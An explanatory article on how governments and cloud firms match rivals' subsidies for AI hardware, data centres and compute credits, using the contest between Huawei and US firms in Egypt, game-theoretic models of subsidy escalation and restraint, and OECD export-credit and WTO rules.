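# Matching Rivals' Subsidies for AI Computing, Cloud Credits and AI Exports

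## What it means to match a rival's subsidy

In trade and industrial policy, matching means offering a buyer or firm support on the same terms that a rival government or company has offered. Governments match each other's tax breaks, aid and loans to foreign customers, and cloud companies match each other's offers of free computing time. A government or company makes a matching claim when it justifies support by saying that a rival has offered the same or soon will. These claims are now common in artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China compete to sell chips and data centres abroad. People who study subsidies disagree about whether matching increases subsidies or limits them.

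Suppose a ministry in a middle-income country wants an AI data centre and receives two bids of similar price and quality. The first seller's government will lend the ministry $100 million at 4% interest, where a commercial bank would charge 7%. The second seller has no such loan to offer, so it asks its own government for the same terms, arguing that it will otherwise lose the contract because of a foreign subsidy, not a better product. The first seller's government is the first mover, and the second seller is making a matching claim.

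The loan is invented, but the situation resembles events in Egypt in 2026. In August the Chinese company Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, with 2,008 of its own chips and a 12-month schedule, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. The US State Department then tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为投标埃及算力中心项目 据报已引起华盛顿警觉* (2026) noted that this may be the first time the two countries have competed directly for one government's AI data centre. In September Egypt announced a data centre using Nvidia technology, with a $200 million first phase and an eventual value of $1 billion, according to The Times of Israel's *Egypt to build $1b AI data center with Nvidia tech*. But elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* found no public record of a formal American offer,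 so outsiders cannot easily tell whether either side matched the other's terms.

### The forms of support and who gives them

The second seller asked for a loan, but its government could help in several other ways.

| Form | What the recipient gets | Who usually gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money with no repayment | National, regional or city governments |
| Tax relief | A smaller tax bill, often through credits for research or investment | The government that levies the tax |
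| Below-market loan | Credit on better terms than private lenders would give | State-owned banks, ministries |
| Guarantee | A public promise to repay the lender if the borrower defaults, which lowers the interest rate | Treasuries, public credit agencies |
| Export credit | A loan, guarantee or insurance that helps a foreign buyer pay for the country's exports | Export credit agencies |
| Tied aid | A grant or very cheap loan that the recipient must spend on the donor's goods or services | Aid agencies, ministries, some export credit agencies |
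| Compute credits | Free or discounted computing time | Governments with public computers, cloud companies |

An export credit agency can be a public institution or a private company acting for a government (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development [OECD], 2019). Some agencies lend directly, while others insure a private bank's loan or pay the bank to charge less interest. More than 90 governments run about 117 of these agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026). Compute credits are newer and have no settled place in subsidy statistics. Credits from a government fit the category of under-priced government goods or services in the OECD's *Government support in industrial sectors* (2023). Credits from a cloud company are a commercial discount, unless a government reimburses the company.

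One sale can combine several forms of support. In 2018 the state-owned Telecom Egypt bought Huawei equipment on $200 million of credit from Huawei. The Bank of China backed that credit with a loan of the same size to Huawei, and the state insurer Sinosure covered the risk, according to AidData's *Bank of China and Huawei provide seller's credit worth $200 million*. A competitor wanting to match these terms would first have had to work out which of the three arrangements included a subsidy, and AidData lists the type of interest as unknown.

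Governments also subsidize firms with different tools. The OECD (2026) tracks grants, tax relief and cheap loans to 525 of the world's largest industrial firms, and finds that companies based in Japan, South Korea and the United States benefit mainly from tax relief, while European ones receive more in grants. Chinese firms get a large share of their support as cheap credit, because state banks and policy banks issue most corporate loans in China. A government without such banks may offer a tax credit to match a cheap loan, but it has to convert both into money to judge whether they are equal.

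### What a cheap loan is worth

The subsidy value of a loan is the amount lent minus the present value of the repayments, discounted at a market interest rate. In symbols, S = L − Σ Pₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ, where S is the subsidy value, L is the amount lent, Pₜ is the repayment in year t and r is the market interest rate.

The ministry would repay the $100 million loan at 4% in ten equal yearly instalments of principal, the usual pattern under the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), a non-binding agreement on the terms of such credits. In the first year it would pay $10 million of principal and $4 million of interest. The interest then falls as the debt shrinks, so the second payment is $13.6 million and the last is $10.4 million. Discounted at 7%, the ten payments are worth $87.2 million today. The subsidy is the difference between that value and the $100 million lent,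 or about $12.8 million.

AI chips may not stay useful for ten years. Over five years, the same loan carries a subsidy of about $7.7 million, because the buyer has less time to benefit from the low rate. (If principal and interest are repaid in level yearly payments, the ten-year and five-year subsidies become $13.4 million and $7.9 million.) The length of a loan can matter as much as its interest rate. In May 2026 Egypt's president approved a $200 million railway loan from the Export-Import Bank of China at 2% over 20 years, with no principal due for the first five, according to Zawya's *Egypt El-Sisi approves $200mln China Eximbank loan for railway project* (2026). Assuming interest due from the start, yearly instalments after the fifth year and a market rate of 7%, the subsidy on such a loan would be about 40% of its face value. But Egypt repays in yuan, so the loan should be compared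 with a yuan market rate, and the subsidy would be smaller if that rate were below 7%.

The benchmark is the weak point of every such calculation, because nobody can observe the rate that a private bank would have charged. If the commercial rate in the example were 6%, the ten-year subsidy would be $8.8 million; at 8% it would be $16.4 million. OECD analysts estimate what private investors would have charged the borrower by adding spreads to a risk-free rate.

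The choice of benchmark can even determine whether lending counts as a subsidy or a profit. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* values the same planned US loans and guarantees in two ways. Discounted at the government's own borrowing rates, as US budget law requires, they save taxpayers $15.3 billion. If the estimate includes the extra return that private investors demand for bearing market risk, they cost $51.9 billion. American export loans are among the programmes that show savings under the first method. A country that lends first can therefore claim in good faith that its lending makes money, while a rival considers the same loan a subsidy to match.

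### Four acts that go by the name of matching

In the narrowest sense, matching a subsidy means meeting a documented offer. The second seller shows that the ministry holds a 4% loan offer, and the seller's government confirms that the offer has official backing, then lends on the same terms. Confirmation is often hard. China's Eximbank puts confidentiality clauses in its loans to foreign governments, according to the US Export-Import Bank (EXIM). The buyer knows the terms but has an incentive to make the rival offer sound generous. "The same terms" must also be defined, because an identical interest rate carries a different subsidy in another currency or after market rates have moved. For tied aid, the OECD rules compare subsidy levels using the discount rate in force when the second government matches.

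Beating a rival's offer differs from matching it, though a seller who asks for a better offer may still call it matching. A lender can beat a 4% offer by charging 3%, which raises the subsidy on a ten-year loan from $12.8 million to $17.0 million. A less visible way is to keep the same rate but lengthen the loan. A ten-year loan at 4% is worth about two-thirds more to the buyer than a rival's five-year loan at 4%.

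A government can also act before any rival offer exists. EXIM asks applicants why they need its support, and one option is potential competition from foreign export credit agencies. According to EXIM, applicants gave this as the main reason for about 87% of its medium- and long-term support by value in 2025, and for 79 of 99 transactions. Applicants supply the reason themselves, and the category covers both actual rival offers and ones the exporter only fears, so the figures don't show how often a foreign agency would have stepped in.

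Governments have a practical reason to move early. American exporters told EXIM that matching a foreign tied-aid offer is "too little, too late", because by then the buyer and the first donor are deep in negotiation. But a government that acts on an expected offer has no terms to copy, so only its own judgment limits how generous its support should be.

The broadest form of matching is to copy a rival's whole programme. Austria's export credit agency introduced the "shopping line", a single credit facility that covers many purchases, often with light paperwork. Germany has since reworked its own version, and France and Belgium run similar products. EXIM, which has none, reports that exporters and lenders compare its requirements unfavourably with these products. Agencies serve similar customers, so they can arrive at similar programmes without copying each other. A programme has a wider reach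 than a matched bid because it stays open after the original contest is over and supports sales in which no subsidised rival took part.

### How to recognise escalation and restraint

Escalation is a rise in the amount, generosity or number of subsidies after matching begins. Restraint is a fall in, or cap on, any of these that results from matching, the threat of it, or an agreement it prompted. The observable measures are total spending, the generosity of terms, the number of governments or companies that subsidise, and how long the support lasts.

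Comparisons of spending depend on what is counted and from what date. EXIM puts worldwide medium- and long-term export and trade-related support at $197.2 billion in 2025 and calls this the highest level in a decade, but its own yearly figures show higher totals in every year from 2016 to 2019. The ten-year high was in one component, export credit that follows the OECD Arrangement, which reached $98.5 billion. All these figures add up the face value of loans, guarantees and insurance, so a $100 million loan at the market rate counts the same as one at 4%, though only the second contains the $12.8 million subsidy. For grants, the amount a government announces can differ from what it pays, because the money can take years to reach companies and some may never reach them.

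Measuring a subsidy's generosity requires a ratio, such as subsidy per dollar lent or subsidy as a share of a firm's sales. This ratio can move in the opposite direction from total spending. The OECD found that semiconductor companies received more subsidy in 2024 than in 2023, but the ratio to sales slipped because their sales grew by 30%. Makers of solar panels received less, but their ratio rose because sales had collapsed. Someone who wants to show escalation can pick whichever measure rose in either industry, so an honest account includes both.

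Counting the countries that subsidise shows how widely subsidies have spread, which totals can hide. By EXIM's count, 17 countries financed exports of services in 2025, up from 14 a year earlier. Duration also matters, because a match that ends with the contract costs far less than one that turns into a yearly programme.

None of these measures identifies a cause. Tied aid from the governments that follow the OECD Arrangement fell by about 42% in 2025, to $5.9 billion. EXIM traces the fall to sharp cuts by South Korea and the United States, and no government made a matching offer of tied aid that year, so the fall is not clear evidence of restraint. A government will also appear to have cut back if it moves its support into channels it does not report. The share of World Trade Organization members that failed to notify their subsidies as the rules require rose from 23% in 1995 to 70% by 2025,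 according to the OECD.

### Why the answer could go either way

The U.S. Code's *Annual competitiveness report* section requires EXIM to tell Congress what it has done to provide competitive financing and what it has done to minimise competition in government-backed export finance. Providing competitive financing may help or hinder the effort to minimise competition, depending on how the country that subsidised first reacts.

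In the data-centre case, the first government offers a subsidy worth $12.8 million in the hope of winning a sale that its exporter might otherwise lose. If the second government matches it, neither bid has a financing advantage, and the ministry chooses on price and quality, as it would have with no subsidies. Only the winner's government lends, so matching costs the loser's government almost nothing. The winner's taxpayers, though, have given the buyer $12.8 million for a contract that their exporter might have won anyway. A government that expects its rival to match therefore has little reason to offer a cheap loan first, and on this reasoning a reliable promise to match would rarely have to be kept.

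The reasoning fails if the first mover doubts that the match will come, or expects it to come too late to change the buyer's mind. It also fails if the first mover can answer with 3% and the second can then go lower still. The buyer gains from every round. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* pointed out that a competing American bid would strengthen Egypt's bargaining position. Other buyers may then ask for what the first one got. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* predicts that the terms Cairo accepts will set the precedent for offers to other governments.

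The effect of a promise to match therefore depends largely on which of the four acts the government means. If it promises to match only documented offers, its rival has a reason not to subsidise, because then neither government will. If it subsidises in anticipation of an offer, it removes that reason, because the rival will face a subsidised competitor whatever it does and may as well subsidise too.

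## What economic models predict when subsidies are matched

In 1985, James Brander and Barbara Spencer published a small model of two competing exporters that shows when a promise to match keeps the other government from subsidising. Much of the later theory of export subsidies extends this model or disputes its assumptions. Their earlier paper, *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, applied the same reasoning to research subsidies. It found that each country has a reason to subsidise, but that the exporting countries are jointly worse off when they all do.

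### Two exporters and one foreign market

Two firms from different countries sell the same product, say AI servers, in a third country that makes none. The price is 100 minus total output, and a server costs 40 to make. The units are arbitrary. Each firm picks the output that maximizes its profit, given what the other produces. Economists call this Cournot competition. Without subsidies, each firm makes 20 servers, the price is 60, and each firm's country gains 400.

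One government now pays its firm 15 for every server it exports. The firm expands to 30 servers, its rival cuts back to 15, and the price falls to 55. The subsidised firm earns 900, but 450 of that comes from taxpayers, so its country gains 450. The other country gains 225.

The firm could not have done this alone. If it made 30 servers without a subsidy while its competitor stayed at 20, it would earn only 300, so the competitor has no reason to believe the threat and cut its own output. A subsidy makes the larger output profitable, so the competitor cuts back. The result depends on the government acting before the firms do.

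If both governments choose freely, each pays a subsidy of 12 per server and each country gains 288. Each would gain 400 if neither government subsidised, but a country that stopped alone would gain only 256. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bown (2024), in *Modern Industrial Policy and the World Trade Organization*, writes that the dominant economic account of the WTO treats it as a way for large countries to escape this kind of dilemma by coordinating their policies.

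| Subsidy per server | Price | First mover gains | Second country gains | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 15 from the first mover only | 55 | 450 | 225 | 1,013 |
| 15 from each | 50 | 250 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 12 from each | 52 | 288 | 288 | 1,152 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay. When both governments subsidise at 12, buyers gain 352 and the exporting countries lose a combined 224, so the world gains 128. This happens because the two firms, with no other competition, were selling too few servers, and the subsidies partly correct that. The calculation ignores the cost of raising taxes. If each unit of revenue costs the economy more than about 0.22 on top of the unit itself, the world's gain disappears. Even so, escalation that hurts both exporting countries can benefit an importing country like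 Egypt. Bown notes that importing countries gain from foreign subsidies in the short run even when they have their own producers, because consumers save more than those producers lose.

### Replying to a subsidy and promising to reply

Suppose the second government sees the subsidy of 15 before the firms set their output. If it matches the subsidy exactly, its country's gain rises from 225 to 250, so it has an incentive to match. The first mover's gain falls from 450 to 250, leaving both countries well below the 400 each started with.

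An exact copy is close to the second government's best reply, but slightly too generous. The best reply is a subsidy of 11.25, which would bring 253. In this model the best reply is always 15 minus a quarter of the other country's subsidy, because a rival's subsidy lowers the price and makes each extra sale worth less. This is a problem for the argument that a government should subsidise because its rival does. The second government would want to pay 15 even if its rival paid nothing, so the rival's subsidy isn't its reason for subsidising and, if anything, gives it a reason to spend less.

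A promise to match, made in advance, can deter the first subsidy. If the first mover believes that any subsidy will meet an identical one, its best choice is zero. Each country gains 400 when neither subsidizes, 361 when both pay 5 per server, and 250 when both pay 15, and no positive matched subsidy brings the gain back to 400. The first mover doesn't have to be certain of the match. If it puts the chance of an exact match at m and otherwise expects no reply, its best subsidy is 15 × (1 − 2m) when m is below one half. It offers 7.5 if the chance is one in four, and nothing if the chance is even or better.

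Without the fixed rule, the second government encourages a larger subsidy instead of deterring one. If the second government is expected to choose whatever subsidy suits it best after seeing the first offer, the first mover offers 20. This is more than it would offer if it expected no reply, because a large offer reduces the second government's subsidy. The second government then offers 10, and the two countries gain 300 and 200.

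So the second government has to bind itself to matching. Matching a subsidy of 15 exactly, when 11.25 would serve it better, reduces its gain by only 3. Staying at zero for as long as the first mover does is much harder, because a surprise subsidy of 15 would raise its gain from 400 to 450.

### Restraint over many contracts

Governments compete for more than one contract, and this gives them a way to enforce restraint. Suppose both begin with no subsidies, on the understanding that if either breaks ranks, both will pay 12 from then on. Cheating brings 450 instead of 400 once. In every later round it brings 288 instead of 400. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a government gives to a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. Restraint pays if

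400 / (1 − δ) ≥ 450 + 288δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 50/162, or about 0.31. The threat is believable because 12 is each government's best reply to 12. It need not last forever, either: a single round at 288 is enough if δ is at least 50/112, about 0.45.

Collie (1993), in *Profit-Shifting Export Subsidies and the Sustainability of Free Trade*, analysed the Brander–Spencer game repeated indefinitely. He found that free trade can last if the two countries are similar enough and give the future enough weight. He also found that a country with a very competitive firm may be better off in a subsidy war than under free trade, in which case the threat of a subsidy war won't deter it from subsidising.

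A threshold of 0.31 seems easy to meet partly because the example's assumptions favor restraint. The two governments have the same costs, see each other's subsidies immediately, have enough money to pay for their own, and face no other exporters.

Hidden terms weaken restraint because a side that cheats can collect 450 for several rounds before anyone responds. The weight each side must place on the future for restraint to hold rises from 0.31 to 0.56 if discovery takes two rounds, and to 0.79 if it takes five. Lenders that put confidentiality clauses in their contracts, as China's Eximbank does, lengthen that delay. In the model, the victim would notice its gain falling to 225, but a real exporter that loses a bid may not be able to tell whether the cause was a hidden subsidy or ordinary differences in price, quality or politics.

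Work on AI development finds the same weakness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while a common disaster becomes more likely the further they outrun safety research. If each firm can hide its progress for a fixed time, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Monitoring shortens the delay but costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that two countries can sustain a pause in AI development only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. In its worked example, cooperation can be sustained for 18.9 months. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The same condition applies to subsidies. In the server market, each government gains 112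 per round from cooperating (400 instead of 288), so neither would pay more than that to monitor the other.

Mistaken accusations undermine restraint more slowly. Suppose that in each round there is a 10% chance that one government wrongly concludes the other has cheated and restraint ends for good. The required δ rises only from 0.31 to 0.34, so both governments still find the arrangement worthwhile. But it now lasts ten rounds on average, and with δ at 0.9 the mistakes eliminate about half the value of restraint. Shorter punishments limit the damage from a mistake but also weaken the deterrent against cheating.

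A threat to match subsidies deters a rival only if the government making it can afford to follow through. If the second government is poorer and can afford no more than 4 per server, the first mover gains 392 in an open subsidy war, almost as much as the 400 from restraint, and would have to give the future a weight of 0.86 to hold back. If the second government's limit is below about 3.4, the first mover prefers the war.

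A third exporting country makes restraint harder even if it joins the arrangement. With three identical firms, each country gains 225 without subsidies, 300 if it alone subsidises and 108 if all do, and the weight each must place on future gains for restraint to last rises to 0.39. If the newcomer stays outside and subsidises as it likes, the other two have no reason to hold back, however patient they are. The newcomer pays a subsidy of 20 per server, and the two that hold back gain 100 each, less than the 108 they would get if all three subsidised. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI finance would face this problem if a third supplier could serve the same buyers. Today's AI hardware market has few such suppliers, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

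The server market also lets both firms make some sales, whereas a ministry buying one data centre usually picks one winner. Suppose the contract is worth 800 and two equal bidders each have an even chance, so each expects 400. A slightly better loan wins nearly the whole 800, so the temptation to cheat grows from 50 to almost 400. An exact match no longer satisfies the second government, because a tie wins the contract only half the time. If open rivalry would cost the exporting countries everything the contract is worth, restraint requires a δ of at least 0.5. If the contract is offered only once, there is no later round in which to punish cheating.

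Some people see leadership in advanced AI as a prize of that kind. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. The contest for the prize accounts for 44% to 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between the two cases, depending on how dangerous full speed is. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories spend half their computing power on research. The laboratories in the model choose how fast to go and receive no subsidies. Still, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that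 binds all three, just as a government that gives up subsidies alone lets its rival take the prize.

Governments can also punish a subsidy with tariffs. Mrazova (2024), in *Trade agreements when profits matter*, finds that tariffs are a harsher punishment than subsidies, so threatening them could restrain less patient governments. However, exporting countries can't put tariffs on each other's sales to Egypt, so they would have to tax other goods they buy from each other. The importing country can tax the subsidised product directly. According to Collie's *Export Subsidies and Countervailing Tariffs*, an exporter that expects only a tariff in reply generally does better to tax its exports than to subsidise them. But an importing country that makes no servers gains from the subsidy and has little reason to stop it.

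### The promises of shops to match prices

Economists first studied matching promises closely in retail. George Hay in 1982 and Steven Salop in 1986 argued that a shop's guarantee to match any lower price can keep prices high by removing competitors' reason to cut theirs. A competitor normally cuts its price to attract customers. If the shop with the guarantee automatically matches the cut, its customers stay, and the competitor has reduced its margin without gaining them.

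The server example has the same structure, with a subsidy in place of the price cut. The resemblance would be closer if each government promised to match the other's export taxes as well as its subsidies. The best choice for both would then be a tax of 15 per server. The price would rise to 70 and each exporting country would gain 450, the same result as a cartel of the two firms. When exporting governments both limit their subsidies, their taxpayers save money, partly at the buyer's expense.

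Later tests partly support the retail theory. James Hess and Eitan Gerstner reported in 1991 that prices in a group of American supermarkets became more alike, and somewhat higher, after price matching began. In Subhasish Dugar's 2007 laboratory experiment, guarantees pushed prices up towards the level a cartel would choose. But Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer showed in 1999 that even a small inconvenience in claiming the match can undo this effect, because a shop that cuts its price then wins customers who would rather not bother with a claim. Sridhar Moorthy and Ralph Winter suggested a more innocent motive in 2006, which is that shops with low costs may use guarantees to signal their low prices to customers who don't compare prices.

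Claiming a match is difficult for government loans. A shop can check a competitor's advertisement in a minute, but an exporter has to prove that a confidential foreign offer exists, and officials then have to estimate its value. A shop also posts its guarantee before its competitor sets a price, while many governments decide whether to match one contract at a time, after the buyer already has an offer. That discretion is what invited an opening subsidy of 20 in the server market. And a shop that matches gives up its own margin, whereas an exporter who asks for a match is spending public money. The retail theory explains how matching could restrain subsidies, but its evidence comes from promises that were public, automatic and easy to check, and few offers of state finance meet all three conditions.

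### When one subsidy encourages another

Whether models predict that governments will subsidise at all depends on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy for an exporting country is usually a tax. A subsidy leads the firm to cut its price, its competitor follows, and both countries lose revenue to the buyer. AI hardware has features of both cases. Suppliers quote prices to a ministry, but they book factory capacity long beforehand, which limits how much they can sell. A government that doesn't know which case it faces can't be sure that its rival gained from subsidising first, let alone that it would gain from matching the subsidy.

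In Brander and Spencer's model, a government also responds to a larger rival subsidy by slightly reducing its own, which doesn't fit the common picture of governments repeatedly raising subsidies in response to each other. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, find that pattern of increases in a model of goods that become more valuable as more people use them, as software and technical standards do. Two firms from different countries sell such goods in one of their home countries. Both governments subsidise their own firm's research, and the importing country can also tax the foreign firm's sales. Each government's subsidy gives the other a reason to raise its own, which economists call strategic complementarity.

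In this model, escalation can do good or harm. Buyers ignore the benefit that their purchase brings to other users, so the market produces too little, and subsidies can correct this. If this benefit is strong and the two goods compete only weakly or complement each other, both countries are better off than with no intervention. If the benefit is weak, or the goods are close substitutes, the policies cause a net loss. If the benefit is of intermediate strength, the importing country gains more than the exporting country loses.

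Hashimzade and Sun consider their result consistent with the sequence of semiconductor and electric-vehicle subsidies in the United States, the European Union and China. But that sequence would look much the same if the governments were all responding to the same shortage or fear, and this problem also affects the data on how often one country's subsidy follows another's. The model has mixed implications for AI exports. Chips become more valuable as more programmers write software for them, which favours subsidies, but two bids to equip the same data centre are very close substitutes, for which the model predicts a loss.

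### Subsidies for computing power and the safety of AI

Models of subsidies for AI computing tend to include only one government. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, a 2026 model, a compute subsidy goes to the company that builds a large AI model, and consumers benefit because other firms can afford to adapt the AI model with more data. The subsidy is worth its cost only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. The paper cites Shenzhen, which offers 500 million yuan a year and covers up to half of a firm's computing costs. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a 2025 model, the government instead pays part of the fee for each use of an AI model, and the developer can respond by changing its price and how openly it shares the AI model. Two governments that spend the same amount per unit may therefore not help their firms or customers equally.

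Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what cheaper computing power does to safety. Developers in their model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

- Performance is p = B × (compute spent on performance)^β.
- Safety is s = A × (compute spent on safety)^α / p^θ.

A and B measure how productive a developer is, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of spending produces results. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its capability increases. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and its chance of causing no disaster is s / (1 + s). The winner collects a fixed prize unless a developer causes a disaster, in which case nobody wins and every developer suffers a loss.

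When the developers are identical and pay the same price, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. If a subsidy leads each developer to double its spending on both performance and safety, s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, a developer's chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90% to about 88%. With θ at 0.5, it rises to about 91%.

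Nobody has measured θ for the systems that governments now subsidise. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. That gives some hope for cheap compute, but it is little evidence about systems that work for days on their own.

A subsidy to a single developer has a different effect. If θ isn't very low, a small subsidy reduces safety, for much the same reason as before. But as the favoured developer's price approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%. Its competitors can no longer keep up, so it is almost sure to win and can put its cheap compute into safety.

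This result relies on strong assumptions. The model fixes the prize, so a developer far ahead gains nothing from a better system. The result might not hold if developers wanted more capable AI for its own sake, or wanted it sooner. The model also assumes that developers choose once, cannot leave the race, know each other's circumstances and buy only one input. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many settings of the model, which is weaker than a proof. They warn against applying conclusions about very large subsidies to moderate ones. Even helping the more cautious developer can backfire, because its less careful competitor may cut corners to keep up.

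The paper models one authority setting compute prices for the sake of safety, with no rival government, so any conclusion about matched subsidies is an inference. If a rival matches a large subsidy, the excluded competitor gets cheap compute again, which removes the dominance that made the subsidy safe. If the two developers are similar and receive equal subsidies, the effect is the same as lowering the price for both, which reduces safety if θ exceeds α/β but can increase it if θ is low. In a similar comparison in the paper, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy halves the price of compute. When θ is high, subsidising both is less safe than subsidising only the more productive one, and giving no subsidy is safest. A government that defends a huge subsidy on safety grounds therefore needs some reason to think its rival can't or won't match it, yet a rival government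 would most want to respond to a subsidy large enough to shut out its own developer.

The effect of extra resources also depends on the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental work as well as people do. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can put resources into both speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

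In the model, matched subsidies could raise or lower the risk. If two governments each subsidize an established developer, the number of competitors stays the same and the extra money may reduce the risk. If each pays to create a national champion that would not otherwise exist, the added competitors increase the risk.

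## What trade and state-aid rules say about matching

In the server model, a government could deter a rival's subsidy only by binding itself to match it exactly. The closest thing to such a rule in world trade is the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, which limits how generous government-backed export loans may be but lets a participant exceed the limits if a rival does so first. The World Trade Organization (WTO) bans export subsidies, with an exception for some loans that follow the Arrangement. The European Union has had its own matching rule since 2023, which covers factories rather than exports. AI companies sell both hardware and services, and these rules cover the hardware much better than the services.

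### The limits on official export loans

The Arrangement has eleven participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a participant. The participants call the Arrangement a gentlemen's agreement. It isn't a legal act of the OECD, and any participant can leave on 180 days' notice.

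The OECD Arrangement on export credits is meant to make exporters compete on price and quality, not on how cheaply their governments lend. The buyer must pay at least 15% of the export contract up front, and official support can cover no more than the other 85%, plus part of the costs in the buyer's own country. The buyer has at most 15 years to repay. On a fixed-rate loan, the government can't charge less than the commercial interest reference rate, which approximates what a first-class domestic borrower would pay in that currency. The government must also charge a premium for the particular buyer's risk of default.

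If the export contract for the ministry's data centre were worth $100 million, a participating government could finance up to $85 million of it, plus some local costs. It could lend at 4% only if the reference rate were 4% or lower, and the risk premium would be added to that interest.

### How a government matches an offer

Suppose the first seller's government ignores these limits, and the second seller asks its own government, a participant in the Arrangement, to do the same. Article 17 lets that government match the terms offered by any other government, including one outside the Arrangement. Article 41 sets the procedure for matching.

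The government must first make "every reasonable effort" to verify that the rival's terms have official backing. A cheap loan from a private bank does not justify matching. If the rival is also a participant, officials can send it an enquiry, which it must answer within seven days. They can also ask for a meeting, and the rival must agree to the request within ten working days. A government outside the Arrangement has no duty to reply, although participants will answer its questions if it answers theirs. Article 41 applies to terms "assumed to be offered", so a government that makes a reasonable effort and learns nothing can apparently still match, which matters most for confidential Chinese loans.

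The government must then notify all the other participants of the terms it intends to support. It follows the same procedure the original offer would have required, even if the original lender was outside the Arrangement and notified nobody. A loan of more than ten years and more than 10 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $14 million, requires ten days' notice. If the wait would run past the bid deadline, the government need only give notice as early as it can.

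The government can then lend, and under Article 17 its matched loan counts as conforming to the Arrangement's limits, however far the original offer exceeded them. The loan's terms can be no better than the rival's. A participant that withdraws its original offer or makes it less generous must tell the others immediately. No article expressly requires the matching government to withdraw as well, though it would struggle to justify its loan as a match once the original offer was gone.

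Under Article 42 of the Arrangement, a participant with reasonable grounds to think that another participant's terms are too generous can report them to the OECD's staff. The lender has two working days to clarify its offer, and any participant can then ask for a meeting within five working days. The terms can't take effect until that meeting has reached an outcome. This is the Arrangement's strongest way to hold up a deal in progress, but participants can't use it against China, because it applies only to each other's offers.

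Participants can also agree on the terms for a single project in advance, through what the Arrangement calls a common line. Any participant can propose one without the others seeing its name on the register. A participant is treated as accepting if it doesn't reply within 28 days, or if it replies that no exporter has asked it for support. An agreed line lasts two years. Participants can still match terms that the line leaves open, which implies that they give up matching on the rest. If every bidder for a data centre came from a participating country, their governments could use a common line to cap the loan before anyone made an offer. They would have little reason to do so if Huawei were also bidding, because the cap would bind them but not China.

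This procedure is a weaker deterrent than the promise in the server model. A participant may match but doesn't have to, so a government thinking of subsidising first can hope that nobody will respond. The notices help because a participant often learns of another's offer before the buyer signs, but lenders outside the Arrangement don't send them.

### Matching tied aid

For tied aid, the Arrangement sets a minimum subsidy instead of a maximum. The subsidy must be worth at least 35% of the aid, or 50% if the recipient is one of the least developed countries. This stops donors from winning contracts with a small subsidy labelled as aid. The 12.8% subsidy in the ministry's ten-year loan at 4% would be far too small to qualify.

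Participants also can't normally offer tied aid to a country whose income per person is above the World Bank's ceiling for lower-middle-income countries, or for a project that could cover its costs with ordinary finance. Aid with a subsidy of 80% or more is generally exempt from both restrictions. A data centre that sells computing time to businesses would probably be ineligible under the second restriction because it is commercially viable, while one built for public hospitals might be eligible.

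Article 38 lets a participant match a rival's tied aid, in the same words as Article 17, but it lacks Article 17's sentence treating matched terms as conforming to the Arrangement. A donor may therefore match a rival's loan with a 20% subsidy, but it cannot be sure that its own loan conforms. The text also does not make clear whether a match can override the limits on eligible countries and projects.

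### The WTO's ban and its safe haven

The WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement) has no general exception for matching. The WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods* defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body, such as a grant, loan, guarantee or tax credit, that benefits the recipient. Article 3 prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imports. Another member can challenge other subsidies only if they go to particular firms, industries or regions and harm its interests, for instance by causing its exporter to lose a sale in a third country.

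An annex to the WTO agreement lists examples of export subsidies. Item (k) covers official loans at rates below what the government pays, or would pay, to borrow the same currency for the same period, if the loans secure a material advantage in export credit terms. This benchmark favours governments with good credit. A 4% loan to the ministry falls outside the description if the lending government borrows at 3.5%, but not if it borrows at 5%.

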